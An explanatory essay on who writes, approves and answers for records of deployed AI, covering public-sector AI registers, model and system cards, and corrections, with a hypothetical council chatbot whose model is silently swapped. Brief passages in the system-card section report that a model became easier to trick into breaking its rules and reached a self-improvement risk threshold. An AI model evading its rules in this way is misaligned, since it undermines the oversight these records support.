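# Who is accountable for the records that describe how a deployed AI behaves

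## What are these records, and what does it mean to be accountable for one?

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence keep records of how their deployed systems behave. These records are maintained documents, and they can be public or internal. A government department lists its AI tools in a public register. A company that releases a model, the trained program at the core of an AI product, publishes test results with it. When a system does damage, someone writes a report on what happened. Citizens, journalists, customers and regulators rely on these records because they can rarely inspect the systems themselves. But a system can change overnight, and its record is usually out of date until someone updates it.

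### The five kinds of record

A register entry describes one AI system, or one use of a system, in a list that a government body keeps. Under the UK's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), each public body writes a short, plain account for the general public and a more detailed one for journalists, civil society groups and other public bodies. It publishes the entry once it pilots or deploys the tool. Registers elsewhere vary a good deal. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Among records that gave the system's lifecycle stage, only about half described a system in operation, so a reader has to check the stage before assuming that a system is in use. The others described pilots, systems still in development, retired systems and a few plans.

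A model card describes a single model's intended uses, test results and limitations. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers release a card of one or two pages with each model. They meant the cards for a wide range of readers, from engineers choosing between models to people affected by a model's output, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

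A system card is a longer document that an AI company publishes when it releases a model. It covers the model and the safeguards around it, such as filters that block certain requests, and describes how both behaved in testing. Customers, outside researchers and regulators read it.

A risk report is closer to an argument than a description. In it, a company periodically explains how much danger it thinks its models pose and why, to readers inside and outside the company who may well disagree.

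An incident report describes one event in which a system caused harm, nearly caused harm or acted outside its limits. It may go to a regulator, a customer or the public.

Most register entries, model cards and system cards date from around launch, when the system has had little contact with real users. Of the five kinds of record, only the risk report is designed to be followed by another edition.

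### Four jobs that people call "owning" a record

The author drafts the record. The maintainer changes it when the system changes. An approver is anyone whose consent the organization needs before it publishes the record. The accountable owner is the one person who must explain the record to others and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

In a small office one person may do all four jobs, but in a large one the jobs are divided unevenly among many people. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a lead collects facts from operational staff, data scientists and suppliers, and the text may then need clearance from the data ethics, legal, communications and senior leadership teams. Maintenance after publication gets less attention, with a recommendation that teams review their records every few months.

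A lawyer who clears a model card agrees that the company can safely publish it. She has probably not run the model, and she isn't vouching that the card is true, though her approval is easy to mistake for a guarantee.

Answering for a system is a different duty from answering for the record about it. In the UK, the senior responsible owner answers for the tool, while a lead, who may be someone else, handles its record. A bad system can have an accurate record, and a false record does harm even when the system works well, because people use the record to decide whether to buy the system, trust it or contest its output.

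### What accountability requires

Organizations like to call themselves accountable. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning, a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organization, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

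Scholars disagree about whether the last element, possible consequences, is necessary. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists on possible consequences because without them the actor is merely handing out information, but he counts even having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister.

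Under this definition, publishing a record does not make anyone accountable. Bovens says transparency is not enough because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. A published record gives a forum the information it needs to start asking questions, and a false record misdirects those questions. Existing registers mostly stop at providing information. Das and Guha found that every register they compared had a field for the responsible organization, but only the US inventory had one for how to appeal, and only the Dutch and US registers covered risks.

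Drawing on Bovens's definition, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that any accountability arrangement for AI must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They add that the accountable person need not be the one who caused the harm. An organization may designate someone because of her rank or because she can explain what happened. The accountable owner of a record is often someone designated in this way.

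### The problem of many hands

The first of those blanks, who is accountable, is hard to fill in a large organization. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He defended personal responsibility, which depends on what a person caused and whether they acted voluntarily, although people sometimes take the phrase to mean that nobody is responsible. He also rejected the usual shortcuts of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody.

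Bovens lists four ways a forum can decide whom to hold accountable in an organization. It can treat the whole organization as the actor, or call the head to answer for everyone below. It can also hold any one member liable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair, or judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate. Most public bodies officially use the second method, and naming an accountable owner for a record is a version of it.

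Its weakness is that the owner may take the blame for something she could not have prevented, or may "take responsibility" in a statement and suffer nothing. To avoid this, Thompson (2017) proposes in *Designing Responsibility* that an organization name overseers in advance, with a specific duty to monitor how it works and to change, or recommend changing, what is defective. If a failure follows and the overseer was not monitoring, she is responsible for that omission, however many other people contributed to the failure. Thompson admits that the role has conflicting demands, because an overseer needs inside knowledge, which comes from being close to colleagues, but also independence from them.

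AI products make the problem of many hands worse because their builders often start from a model that another company trained. Cooper and colleagues point out that this model is itself the work of many people. They consider tracing the resulting harms a solvable technical problem, provided somebody does it.

### A council, a chatbot and a new model

Suppose an English city council runs a chatbot on its website to answer tenants' questions about housing. A supplier built the model and sells the product; the council added its own housing policies and instructions. In March the council publishes a register entry, in which it states that the chatbot runs on version 3 of the supplier's model, answered 188 of 200 test questions correctly, and passes questions about eviction deadlines to a housing officer rather than working them out itself. In May the chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she cannot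 ask for a review of a decision. The council writes an incident report, the supplier adjusts the model, and the report ends with an assurance that the fault is fixed.

In September the supplier replaces version 3 with version 4. The product keeps its name and the web page looks the same. The new model works out eviction deadlines by itself and gets some of them wrong.

| Record | What is wrong with it now | Who could know | Who could correct it | Who would face questions |
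|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's register entry | The version, the test score and the sentence on eviction deadlines | The supplier knows of the swap; council staff could find its effects by retesting | The council | The council's head of housing |
| Supplier's model card for version 3 | True of version 3, but no longer a description of the chatbot | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier's product manager |
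| Supplier's system card for version 3 | The same, and its safeguard tests may not hold for version 4 | The supplier's testers | The supplier | The supplier's product manager |
| Supplier's latest risk report | Its argument does not cover version 4 | The supplier's safety staff | The supplier, in a new edition or an addendum | The supplier's management |
| Council's incident report from May | The account of the event still holds; the assurance of a fix may not | Council staff, if they repeat the tenant's question | The council | The council's head of housing |

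The supplier knows that the model changed, but has never tried version 4 on this council's policies. The council could discover the change in behavior in an afternoon by rerunning its 200 questions, but has no reason to think it should. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three explanations for why an organization using AI may be unaware of risks further up the supply chain, and each could apply here. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realize that they have created a risk. Or the risk may appear only when separate pieces of technology are combined, such as a new model and an old policy document.

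This can happen without anyone behaving badly. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus, who found that engineers may take responsibility only for the components they directly control. The supplier may publish an excellent model card for version 4, and the council's register entry was accurate when it was published. Both can defend their own paperwork, but the tenant who relied on the register still misses her deadline.

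A local reporter who hears about it will ring the council. The head of housing will then have to explain why the chatbot gave a tenant the wrong date, and why the council had promised in its own entry that the chatbot would not give any dates. She can fairly pass part of the first question to the supplier, but the council has to answer the second because the supplier cannot edit the entry.

On Thompson's account, not being told about the swap excuses her only if her ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. She can be at fault without having foreseen this particular swap if she should have known that such changes were likely, and suppliers do replace models. Her excuse is much weaker if the council had given her, or someone under her, the job of checking the entry. If nobody was given that job, the blame shifts toward whoever failed to assign it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*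 would hold the council primarily responsible while also considering what the supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented, which seems right for the wrong date.

Whether this counts as accountability in Bovens's sense depends on who can make the head of housing answer. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and certain arm's-length public bodies but only recommended for the wider public sector, so the council published its entry by choice. Bovens allows for obligations that actors impose on themselves, so a voluntary entry can still be part of an accountability relationship. But some forum has to take it up, such as a committee of councillors that summons her, because publishing the entry on a web page is not enough if nobody asks about it.

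### Two tests for any record

The first test is whether the record matches the system now in use. A product can keep the same name through several models, so the record has to be checked against the one that is running. Mitchell and colleagues included a version field in the model card partly so that readers could tell whether they had the latest version, but the field helps only if someone can also find out which version is running. An incident report describes the past and can stay as written, but whatever it leads readers to believe about the present, such as that a fault is gone, must still be true.

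The second test is whether the record is specific enough that some observation could contradict it. The UK guidance contains a fictional entry for a tool that allocates school places, in which the council requires a score above 0.85 on a measure of equal treatment by sex and religion and reconfigures the model if the score drops below that. Anyone with the data could check whether the council had done so. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms and looked at the cards they had written. Some cards warned only that a model "may contain stereotypes", which no output could refute. Another gave the prompts its developers had used to look for bias, with accuracy figures by gender, race and age. One developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card. Interviews with 17 volunteers cannot show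 how common such disclaimers are.

A record can pass both tests, by being current and precise, and still leave out the one thing a tenant needed to know. The tests also conflict, because a vague record is easier to keep current than a precise one. If the council had written in March that its chatbot "may occasionally provide incomplete information", the sentence would have been true of version 3, and it would be true of version 4 and anything the supplier installs later, but tenants would have learned nothing from it. The sentence about eviction deadlines became false in September, and because it was specific, a tenant could see that it was false by comparing the entry with the chatbot's answers.

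## Who writes and approves entries in government AI registers?

Someone at the council had to write the sentence about eviction deadlines, and other people had to approve it. The UK government has issued instructions for writing and approving such entries. Central departments must follow them, but councils can choose whether to, so the full procedure is easier to see in a department. Suppose a department buys a chatbot much like the council's to answer questions from people applying for home insulation grants.

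### From a list of tools to a published entry

The department first has to identify which tools it needs to register. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, every department has a single point of contact, an official who looks for tools that need an entry and makes sure someone completes each one, but generally leaves the writing to others. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a tool needs an entry if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or if it deals with the public directly. The grant chatbot needs one because it deals with the public directly. The same software answering civil servants' questions about broken laptops would not, though a department could still register it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did this with an internal chatbot for staff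 questions about HR, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

Next the department picks a lead. The central team that runs the standard, now part of the Government Digital Service, suggests asking who is responsible for delivering the project, who has the information or knows who does, who has the expertise, and who "has the time and resources to complete the template". For the grant chatbot, the lead will probably be the project manager. She knows the tool, but she is also describing her own work, and she may move to another project soon after launch.

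The lead gathers facts by holding a workshop, meeting people one at a time or sending the form around. She can also copy from impact assessments and the supplier's documents if she checks with the people concerned that the text is still right. She needs much information that only the supplier has. The central team advises her to approach the supplier through the commercial contact and, if the company worries about its intellectual property, to go over the questions with it and show how general they are. Under the 2024 policy, public bodies should also tell suppliers what they will have to disclose as early as the invitation to tender. Even when the supplier is willing to answer, the lead cannot check most of its answers. In the guidance's fictional entry for a school-places tool, the supplier runs the regular tests of the model, and the council reports that it does.

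The central team says most teams take about three to five hours to write the entry once they have the information. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) now has one sheet for the general public and eight for specialists, so that would average roughly 20 to 35 minutes a sheet. The estimate leaves out the time spent chasing colleagues and waiting for approvals, and the central team doesn't estimate how long it takes to keep an entry current.

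The lead should find out at the start which teams have to clear the text, because they look for different things. Communications staff and senior managers prepare for press interest. Security staff look for details that would help an attacker, and lawyers may have to settle what the supplier can keep confidential. Under the 2024 policy, if the department would not release sensitive text in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, it can substitute a more general description or mark the field exempt. Every approver can ask for a sentence to be cut or made vaguer, but none of them has to try the chatbot to check that the entry is accurate.

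The lead then emails the form to the central team. A reviewer there reads it, adds comments in a dedicated column and agrees changes with the lead. She checks that a general reader could understand the entry and that the lead has filled in every field that applies. The guidance describes this as "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". If the lead promises in the entry that the chatbot passes every question about appeals to a caseworker, the reviewer may ask what "passes" means, but she doesn't have to test the promise by asking the chatbot about an appeal. Pi and colleagues therefore call the register self-reported and unverified. They relied on official documents and published entries and did no interviews, so they may have missed reviewers who do more than the rules require.

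Finally, the central team publishes the entry on GOV.UK, the government's website. It encourages the department to post the entry on its own site too, which helps readers find it but can leave the department with a second copy to correct.

### The name on the entry

The published entry names an organization, a team and a senior responsible owner. In the fictional school-places entry, the owner is the "Head of Education Division". The owner should usually not be the person who runs the project day to day, and ideally is responsible for both how the tool is built and how staff use it. For the grant chatbot, that might be the director in charge of grants.

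It is less clear whether the director is also accountable for the entry. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance makes the owner accountable for the tool and leaves the entry to the lead, but Pi and colleagues describe the owner as accountable for keeping the entry accurate, complete and up to date. If they are right, every UK entry has a formally accountable owner. A director questioned about a chatbot would also struggle to argue that she was not responsible for her department's description of it. But Pi and colleagues studied how the register is meant to work, so their evidence cannot show whether any owner has ever had to explain a wrong entry.

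The entry identifies the owner by job title and gives a team's contact address. The central team sensibly prefers a team address because it still works after one person leaves, and because publishing an individual's address makes it easier to target that person with fraudulent emails. But a job title refers to whoever holds the post today. If the director in March has left by September, a reader cannot tell from the entry who was director when the department published a false sentence or failed to correct one. The department could look this up, and would have to under Thompson's account of responsibility, which judges people by what they did or neglected to do.

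China's register, which covers companies' public-facing services, does identify an individual. Pi and colleagues report that a company must submit identity documents and proof of employment for the person responsible for the algorithm, and report any change to its filing within ten working days. A company cannot lawfully launch the service until it has registered. The regulator publishes very little of what it collects, and Pi and colleagues are unsure whether it can check such detailed filings.

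### After publication

Most of this procedure comes from a version of *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) that the government revised on 8 May 2025, according to its update history, so details such as the choice of lead and the estimate of hours may have changed. The earlier version recommended a review "every few months" and let teams ask the central team for a correction at any time. Pi and colleagues, citing the 2025 edition, describe regular reviews and a duty to update the entry promptly after a "substantive change". Their examples are a pilot that goes into full production, new data for training, validating or refining the tool, and a change in the wider process in which staff use it.

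This is an improvement because it ties updates to events, not just the calendar. But none of the three examples plainly covers a supplier replacing the model behind the grant chatbot, as the council's supplier did. The list is not exhaustive, and most people would call a new model a substantive change. However, the department decides what counts, and it can only decide about changes it has heard of. There is also no fixed deadline.

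A department that stops using a tool should send in a revised entry marked "Retired". When the central team changes the template, departments can leave their old entries in the old format until they have another reason to revise them.

Pi and colleagues found no formal consequence for failing to update an entry, and they describe one that went out of date. In 2022, while the standard was still voluntary, the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces published an entry for a tool meant to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. It listed 46 risk factors and included a promise to supply an impact assessment before deployment. As of 2025, the entry had no assessment and did not mention that the police had put the tool on hold, which readers could learn only from other sources. The assessment may never have been due, because the project stopped, but anyone relying on the entry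 would think the police were still preparing to use the tool.

The government uses funding to put some pressure on central departments to publish entries. Ian Murray, a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, told Parliament in February 2026 that the standard is a matter of policy, not law. According to his answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a team must commit to publishing an entry before it receives funds for a tool within the standard's scope.

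The guidance for officials is less strict. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires a team going through spending control to explain how it meets the commitment only if its request has a high risk rating or falls under the closer form of control. A team that answers "no" must say why, but its request is not automatically rejected. The minister spoke a year after that guidance came out, and the government may have tightened it since. Either way, the check cannot catch a wrong entry, because the team makes its promise before anyone writes the entry, and possibly before the chatbot exists. Pi and colleagues note that a House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular review and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

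### How much of the government the UK register covers

The government began requiring departments to publish entries in 2024, and the register has grown quickly since. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 entries in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. There were 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. By 23 November 2026 there were 157. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated private count and a weaker source, lists 136 entries from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each.

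Nobody knows what share of the government's AI these entries cover. The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published entries for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025, and it calls the result a "full picture" of algorithms in central government services. But that count excludes arm's-length bodies, public organizations that work at some distance from ministers and include many of the ones people deal with directly. It also excludes tools that departments found or bought after March 2025, and any they overlooked, since each body draws up its own list. The central team works with departments' chief data officers to find tools and complete entries, according to the Open Government Partnership, an international group that promotes openness in government. The work is slow because departments have to sift through a great deal of data.

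When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government keeps a register of AI systems across departments, Murray pointed to the transparency standard, as Parallel Parliament records. Eleven days later, asked how many AI tools were in live use, he gave no number and said there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". These answers are consistent only if the register lists what departments have chosen or remembered to declare. A reader who finds no entry for the grant chatbot cannot tell whether the department has no such chatbot or forgot to register it.

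### Other governments' officials

Under M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House's budget office, each US federal agency has a senior official, the chief AI officer, who oversees its use of AI and usually its yearly inventory of AI systems. The memorandum's main purpose, as its title indicates, is to accelerate the use of AI. The officer who oversees the inventory is therefore also expected to increase the number of systems in it, which may encourage thorough counting but gives the officer less reason to describe a system's faults in detail.

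The Department of Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer much more power. A directive it quietly released in October 2026, in effect since September, lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes two critics. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the officer can lift a ban indefinitely without telling Congress or the public and without an independent check by the department's privacy and civil rights staff. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, acknowledges that waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but expects any competent officer to find a justification.

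The government-wide condition should protect the department's inventory, because the budget office requires it and the department cannot waive that requirement. The department's own documentation rules lack this protection. When Wilkinson asked about a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people, a spokesperson for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, replied that its use of AI was subject to "applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements". If those requirements come from the directive, the chief AI officer can now lift them, and the public might not find out. Wilkinson reports no case of the officer lifting them.

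Australian agencies publish transparency statements, which are much less detailed than register entries because each covers an agency's whole use of AI. Government policy also requires each agency to have an accountable official. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission* describes how one regulator divides the work. The page is on an independent site that archives the statements and summarizes changes with the help of an AI model. Until September 2026, one executive at the commission was both accountable official and chief AI officer. The commission then made its executive director for digital, data and technology the accountable official, and its executive director for markets the chief AI officer. It has an AI board that approves uses, and an internal register in which uses have accountable owners. It has committed to updating its public statement after significant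 changes and at least every twelve months.

The internal register assigns owners to uses of AI, which is closer to what a person affected by a particular system would need. The public statement identifies two executives who together are accountable for all of the commission's AI use. Someone outside the commission can therefore complain to a senior person, but that person may know little about the system in question.

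The Dutch register is about eight times as large as the British one. In April 2026 it held over 1,300 algorithms from more than 500 public bodies, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on a Dutch government site. The difference in size is a poor measure of openness, because many of the Dutch entries come from bodies such as municipalities, which the British mandate leaves out. The Dutch register also averages fewer than three algorithms per body, which suggests that many are missing there too. Amsterdam, which had run its own register since 2019, merged it into the national one in January 2025 and saved on management costs.

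Dutch public bodies describe their own algorithms in the national register. The interior ministry tries to make sure entries are technically correct and easy to understand, and it has asked the government's audit service to study how consistently organizations fill them in. Digital Government gives no job title for the person who drafts or approves an entry. Pi and colleagues class the Dutch register as voluntary, so each body presumably decides who does this work.

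| | Who writes | Who approves | Who is named | What triggers an update | If nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK register entry | A lead, using facts from colleagues and the supplier | Ethics, legal, communications and senior staff as needed, then a central check of language and completeness | Senior responsible owner, by job title | A substantive change, as the department defines it, and regular review | No formal penalty |
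| US inventory entry | Agency staff | Usually the chief AI officer oversees the inventory | The agency | The next yearly inventory | Unclear |
| Australian transparency statement | The agency | Unclear | Accountable official, by job title | A significant change, or twelve months | Unclear |
| Dutch register entry | The public body | Left to each body | The public body | Left to each body | Probably nothing, as registering is voluntary |

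### What the writers get out of it

In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) examined who benefits from register entries in the Netherlands, interviewing 27 people and analyzing 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public bodies that publish entries, and the others worked for oversight authorities and watchdog groups, the readers best placed to act on them.

Those readers did not find the register useful, and she found that public bodies were selective about what they disclosed. This weakens the case that registers create accountability. In Bovens's terms, the oversight authorities and watchdogs are the forum, and they will have trouble asking good questions about entries they get little from.

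But Nieuwenhuizen also found that having to register an algorithm may push a public body to use it more responsibly, which she calls a disciplining effect. For example, a civil servant who reaches the question about impact assessments has to find out whether anyone did one. If nobody did, she might raise the problem with her manager before the entry is published. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise for public organizations" but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

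People who run registers tend to agree that registering an algorithm disciplines the organization using it. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights and ethics team, told Digital Government that being open about an algorithm pushes an organization to stay critical of it. The British central team recommends completing the form even when a department cannot publish any of it, because doing so makes the team think through risks and responsibilities. Both sources have a stake in registers, and 27 interviews cannot establish that any system improved. Nieuwenhuizen describes the disciplining effect only as potential. To test it, someone would have to compare the changes public bodies made to their systems before and after registering them.

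If the effect is real, it depends on who fills in the form. A project manager who discovers that nobody assessed the grant chatbot can at least try to delay the launch. A colleague who became the lead because she had a free week can record the gap, but she will need someone more senior to act on it.

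## Who writes and approves model cards and system cards?

AI companies set their own procedures for writing model cards and system cards, and they disclose little about those procedures. Civil servants who write register entries at least get instructions from a central team.

### The 2019 proposal

Mitchell and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed model cards because people kept discovering a model's faults only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then documented how badly such systems did on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues therefore mainly asked developers to test a model separately on different groups of people, and on combinations such as older men, and to publish the results. Their sample card for a model that detects smiles shows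 that its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

Developers also have to state what the model is unsuitable for and which data they used to train and test it. The smile detector, for example, was meant for uses like drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, not for judging emotions.

One field on the card identifies the person or organization that developed the model, partly so that readers can look for conflicts of interest, and another gives an address for questions. The card has no field for who wrote or approved it. Mitchell and colleagues seem to have assumed that developers would write their own cards, which was reasonable for a smile detector built by a few researchers. They also seem to have expected policy, privacy and legal experts to help with delicate points, such as which groups a developer can responsibly identify from a photograph.

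The second sample card by Mitchell and colleagues covers a model that scores how "toxic" an online comment is, and compares the model's first version with its fifth. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some of its users had already noticed, and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each release, but they did not assign anyone the job.

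"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. It says that cards are unlikely to be standardized enough in the near term to prevent misleading ones, and recommends outside audits and adversarial testing as well. Under its proposal, a card would accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the model's likely benefits outweighed its risks. Deciding to release a model and describing it were therefore separate tasks, and the proposal left open who should do either.

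### From two pages to 319

Developers can describe a smile detector in two pages because it performs one task. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs, and its developer has to test each of these uses. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the system card Anthropic published with those two models in June 2026 has 319 pages.

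System cards have also come to serve partly as evidence that a company followed its own safety rules, as well as describing its product. The large AI companies have adopted safety policies that define thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. To apply such a policy, a company has to judge which thresholds a new model has reached, and it publishes that judgment in the system card. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing these findings with each of its most advanced models. Some of what a system card contains now also bears on legal duties in California and the European Union, which OpenAI (2026) addresses in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

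No one person knows enough to write such a document alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers conversations with teenagers, medical advice, hacking and the model's ability to speed up AI research, among other topics. OpenAI's security experts supervised the model as it attacked a web browser and an operating system. Two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, also ran tests, and OpenAI summarized the results. In Irregular's main test, the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor. Whoever edits a card like this relies on dozens of colleagues and several outside partners to describe their own work correctly. This is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

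### Whose name is on the card

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names individual authors on the front of its cards. The title page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, names only the company. The web page for OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "OpenAI" as the author. The GPT-6 Astra card has no list of authors at the front or the back.

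In these cards, the company refers to itself as "we". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, quotes passages from OpenAI's November card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that use "we determined" to report that the models had reached various thresholds. The "we" could be the people who ran the tests, a committee or the chief executive.

There is a decent case for making the company as a whole answer for a card. The company decides what to publish and can correct it, and a junior researcher shouldn't have to face the press over a chart. In Bovens's terms, the company is treating the whole organization as the actor. But unless one person within the company must explain the card, everybody shares responsibility for its mistakes, and the people who could best explain a chapter may have changed jobs.

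In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. On either account, Jain is the obvious person to question about the chapters of a system card on those subjects. But this is an inference from the reporting lines, and OpenAI has not said that she is accountable for the text.

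Both companies record corrections. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and had added six dated notes to its change log by the end of the month. The most important for users is probably the one on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. OpenAI had misconfigured the test and revised the model's scores after they had been wrong for 19 days. Another note concerns the alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within its instructions and limits. OpenAI added that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable everywhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also has a change log.

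Anthropic's corrections came even sooner. In April, one day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company removed a quotation attributed to that model because Claude Opus 4.6 had produced it. It took two days to correct its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, where figures in three sections were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Anthropic releases models of this class in two forms with different safeguards, so a reader could have credited one product with the other's results.

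These notes are good evidence that somebody at each company maintains the card in the first weeks, but they don't show who found a mistake or who agreed to the change. A few corrections probably came from outside partners. In April Anthropic revised its account of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the group's latest report, and in June it added a missing credit to CAIS, another outside group, for its work on a test. Partners know whom to contact, but an ordinary reader who suspects that a score is wrong may have to write to a general address or complain in public and hope that someone notices, even though Mitchell and colleagues wanted every card to list a contact for questions.

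### Approving the release and approving the text

Companies are clearer about who approves a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. It reviews two internal reports, one on the model's abilities and one on its safeguards, and advises on whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card still described the same two steps, with the group making a recommendation and the leadership deciding.

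Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a part in such decisions. One official is easier for an outsider to question than a committee, if the official agrees.

OpenAI's approval covers the safeguards and the launch. OpenAI says in the card that the internal Safeguards Report informed the group's recommendation and the leadership's finding that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". The public gets a summary of that report, without details that might help an attacker. If the employee who wrote the summary overstated the safeguards, the group could still have been right to approve the launch based on the full report, and nobody outside OpenAI could compare the summary with the report.

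Someone at OpenAI presumably also approves the card before publication, but the HealthBench error still got through. The Safety Advisory Group would have had little reason to catch it, because the framework is about the most severe risks and a medical test score has no obvious bearing on them. The error might still have mattered a great deal to a hospital choosing between models.

A company can also describe a model honestly and still be wrong to think it is ready for release. After reading the GPT-6.2 card, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and for reporting plainly that the new models had become easier to trick into breaking their rules. But he doubted that the company's precautions would be enough when it mattered most. An official who approves only the release is accountable for judging whether the model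 is ready, and it is not clear that anyone in particular is accountable for whether the card describes it honestly.

### Models that anyone can change

Some developers let anyone download a model, modify it and share the result. Many use the website Hugging Face, where whoever uploads a model can write its card. The same person may therefore build the model, describe it and approve the description, and nobody else has to read the card before it goes online.

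In 2022 Hugging Face published its *Model Card Guidebook* to make model cards easier to write. It includes a template and a tool that lets a team divide the sections among its members. For its *User Studies*, the company also surveyed eight people, including two engineers, a lawyer, a research intern and an executive assistant. The section on bias, risks and limitations was the second one they looked at when reading a card, and among the hardest to write. Eight people are too few to generalize from, but it makes sense that uploaders would rather put off the sections readers most want, since describing a risk takes more work than copying a test score.

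Hugging Face responded by suggesting text to people writing new model cards. Its staff collected the limitations and bias sections from the cards of popular models and sorted them by type of model, with a default text for models of unknown type. They also used templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models. Hugging Face reports that the suggestions increased the number of cards. The drawback is that an uploader who accepts the text unchanged is only the nominal author of the card's warning, which may come from someone who has never used the model.

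The writer's job also affects what goes into a card. In the same study, Hugging Face relays a concern that engineers tend to stress only certain kinds of information, while cards written by product managers become disconnected from the people who built the model. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics, and those cards look like engineers' work. All ten explained the data, the training process or the test results. Risk assessments were less common, appearing in four of the five cards drawn from a pool that earlier studies had praised and two of the five drawn from models then trending on Hugging Face. The sample is again small, and choosing half of it from praised cards probably makes model cards look better overall than they are.

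| | Named author | Who approves the release | Who vouches for the text | Record of corrections | Where a reader can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic system card | The company | Includes the Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear | Change log | Unclear |
| OpenAI system card | The company | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear | Change log | Unclear |
| Card on Hugging Face | The account that uploads the model | The uploader | The uploader, if anyone | Edit history | The model's public discussion page |

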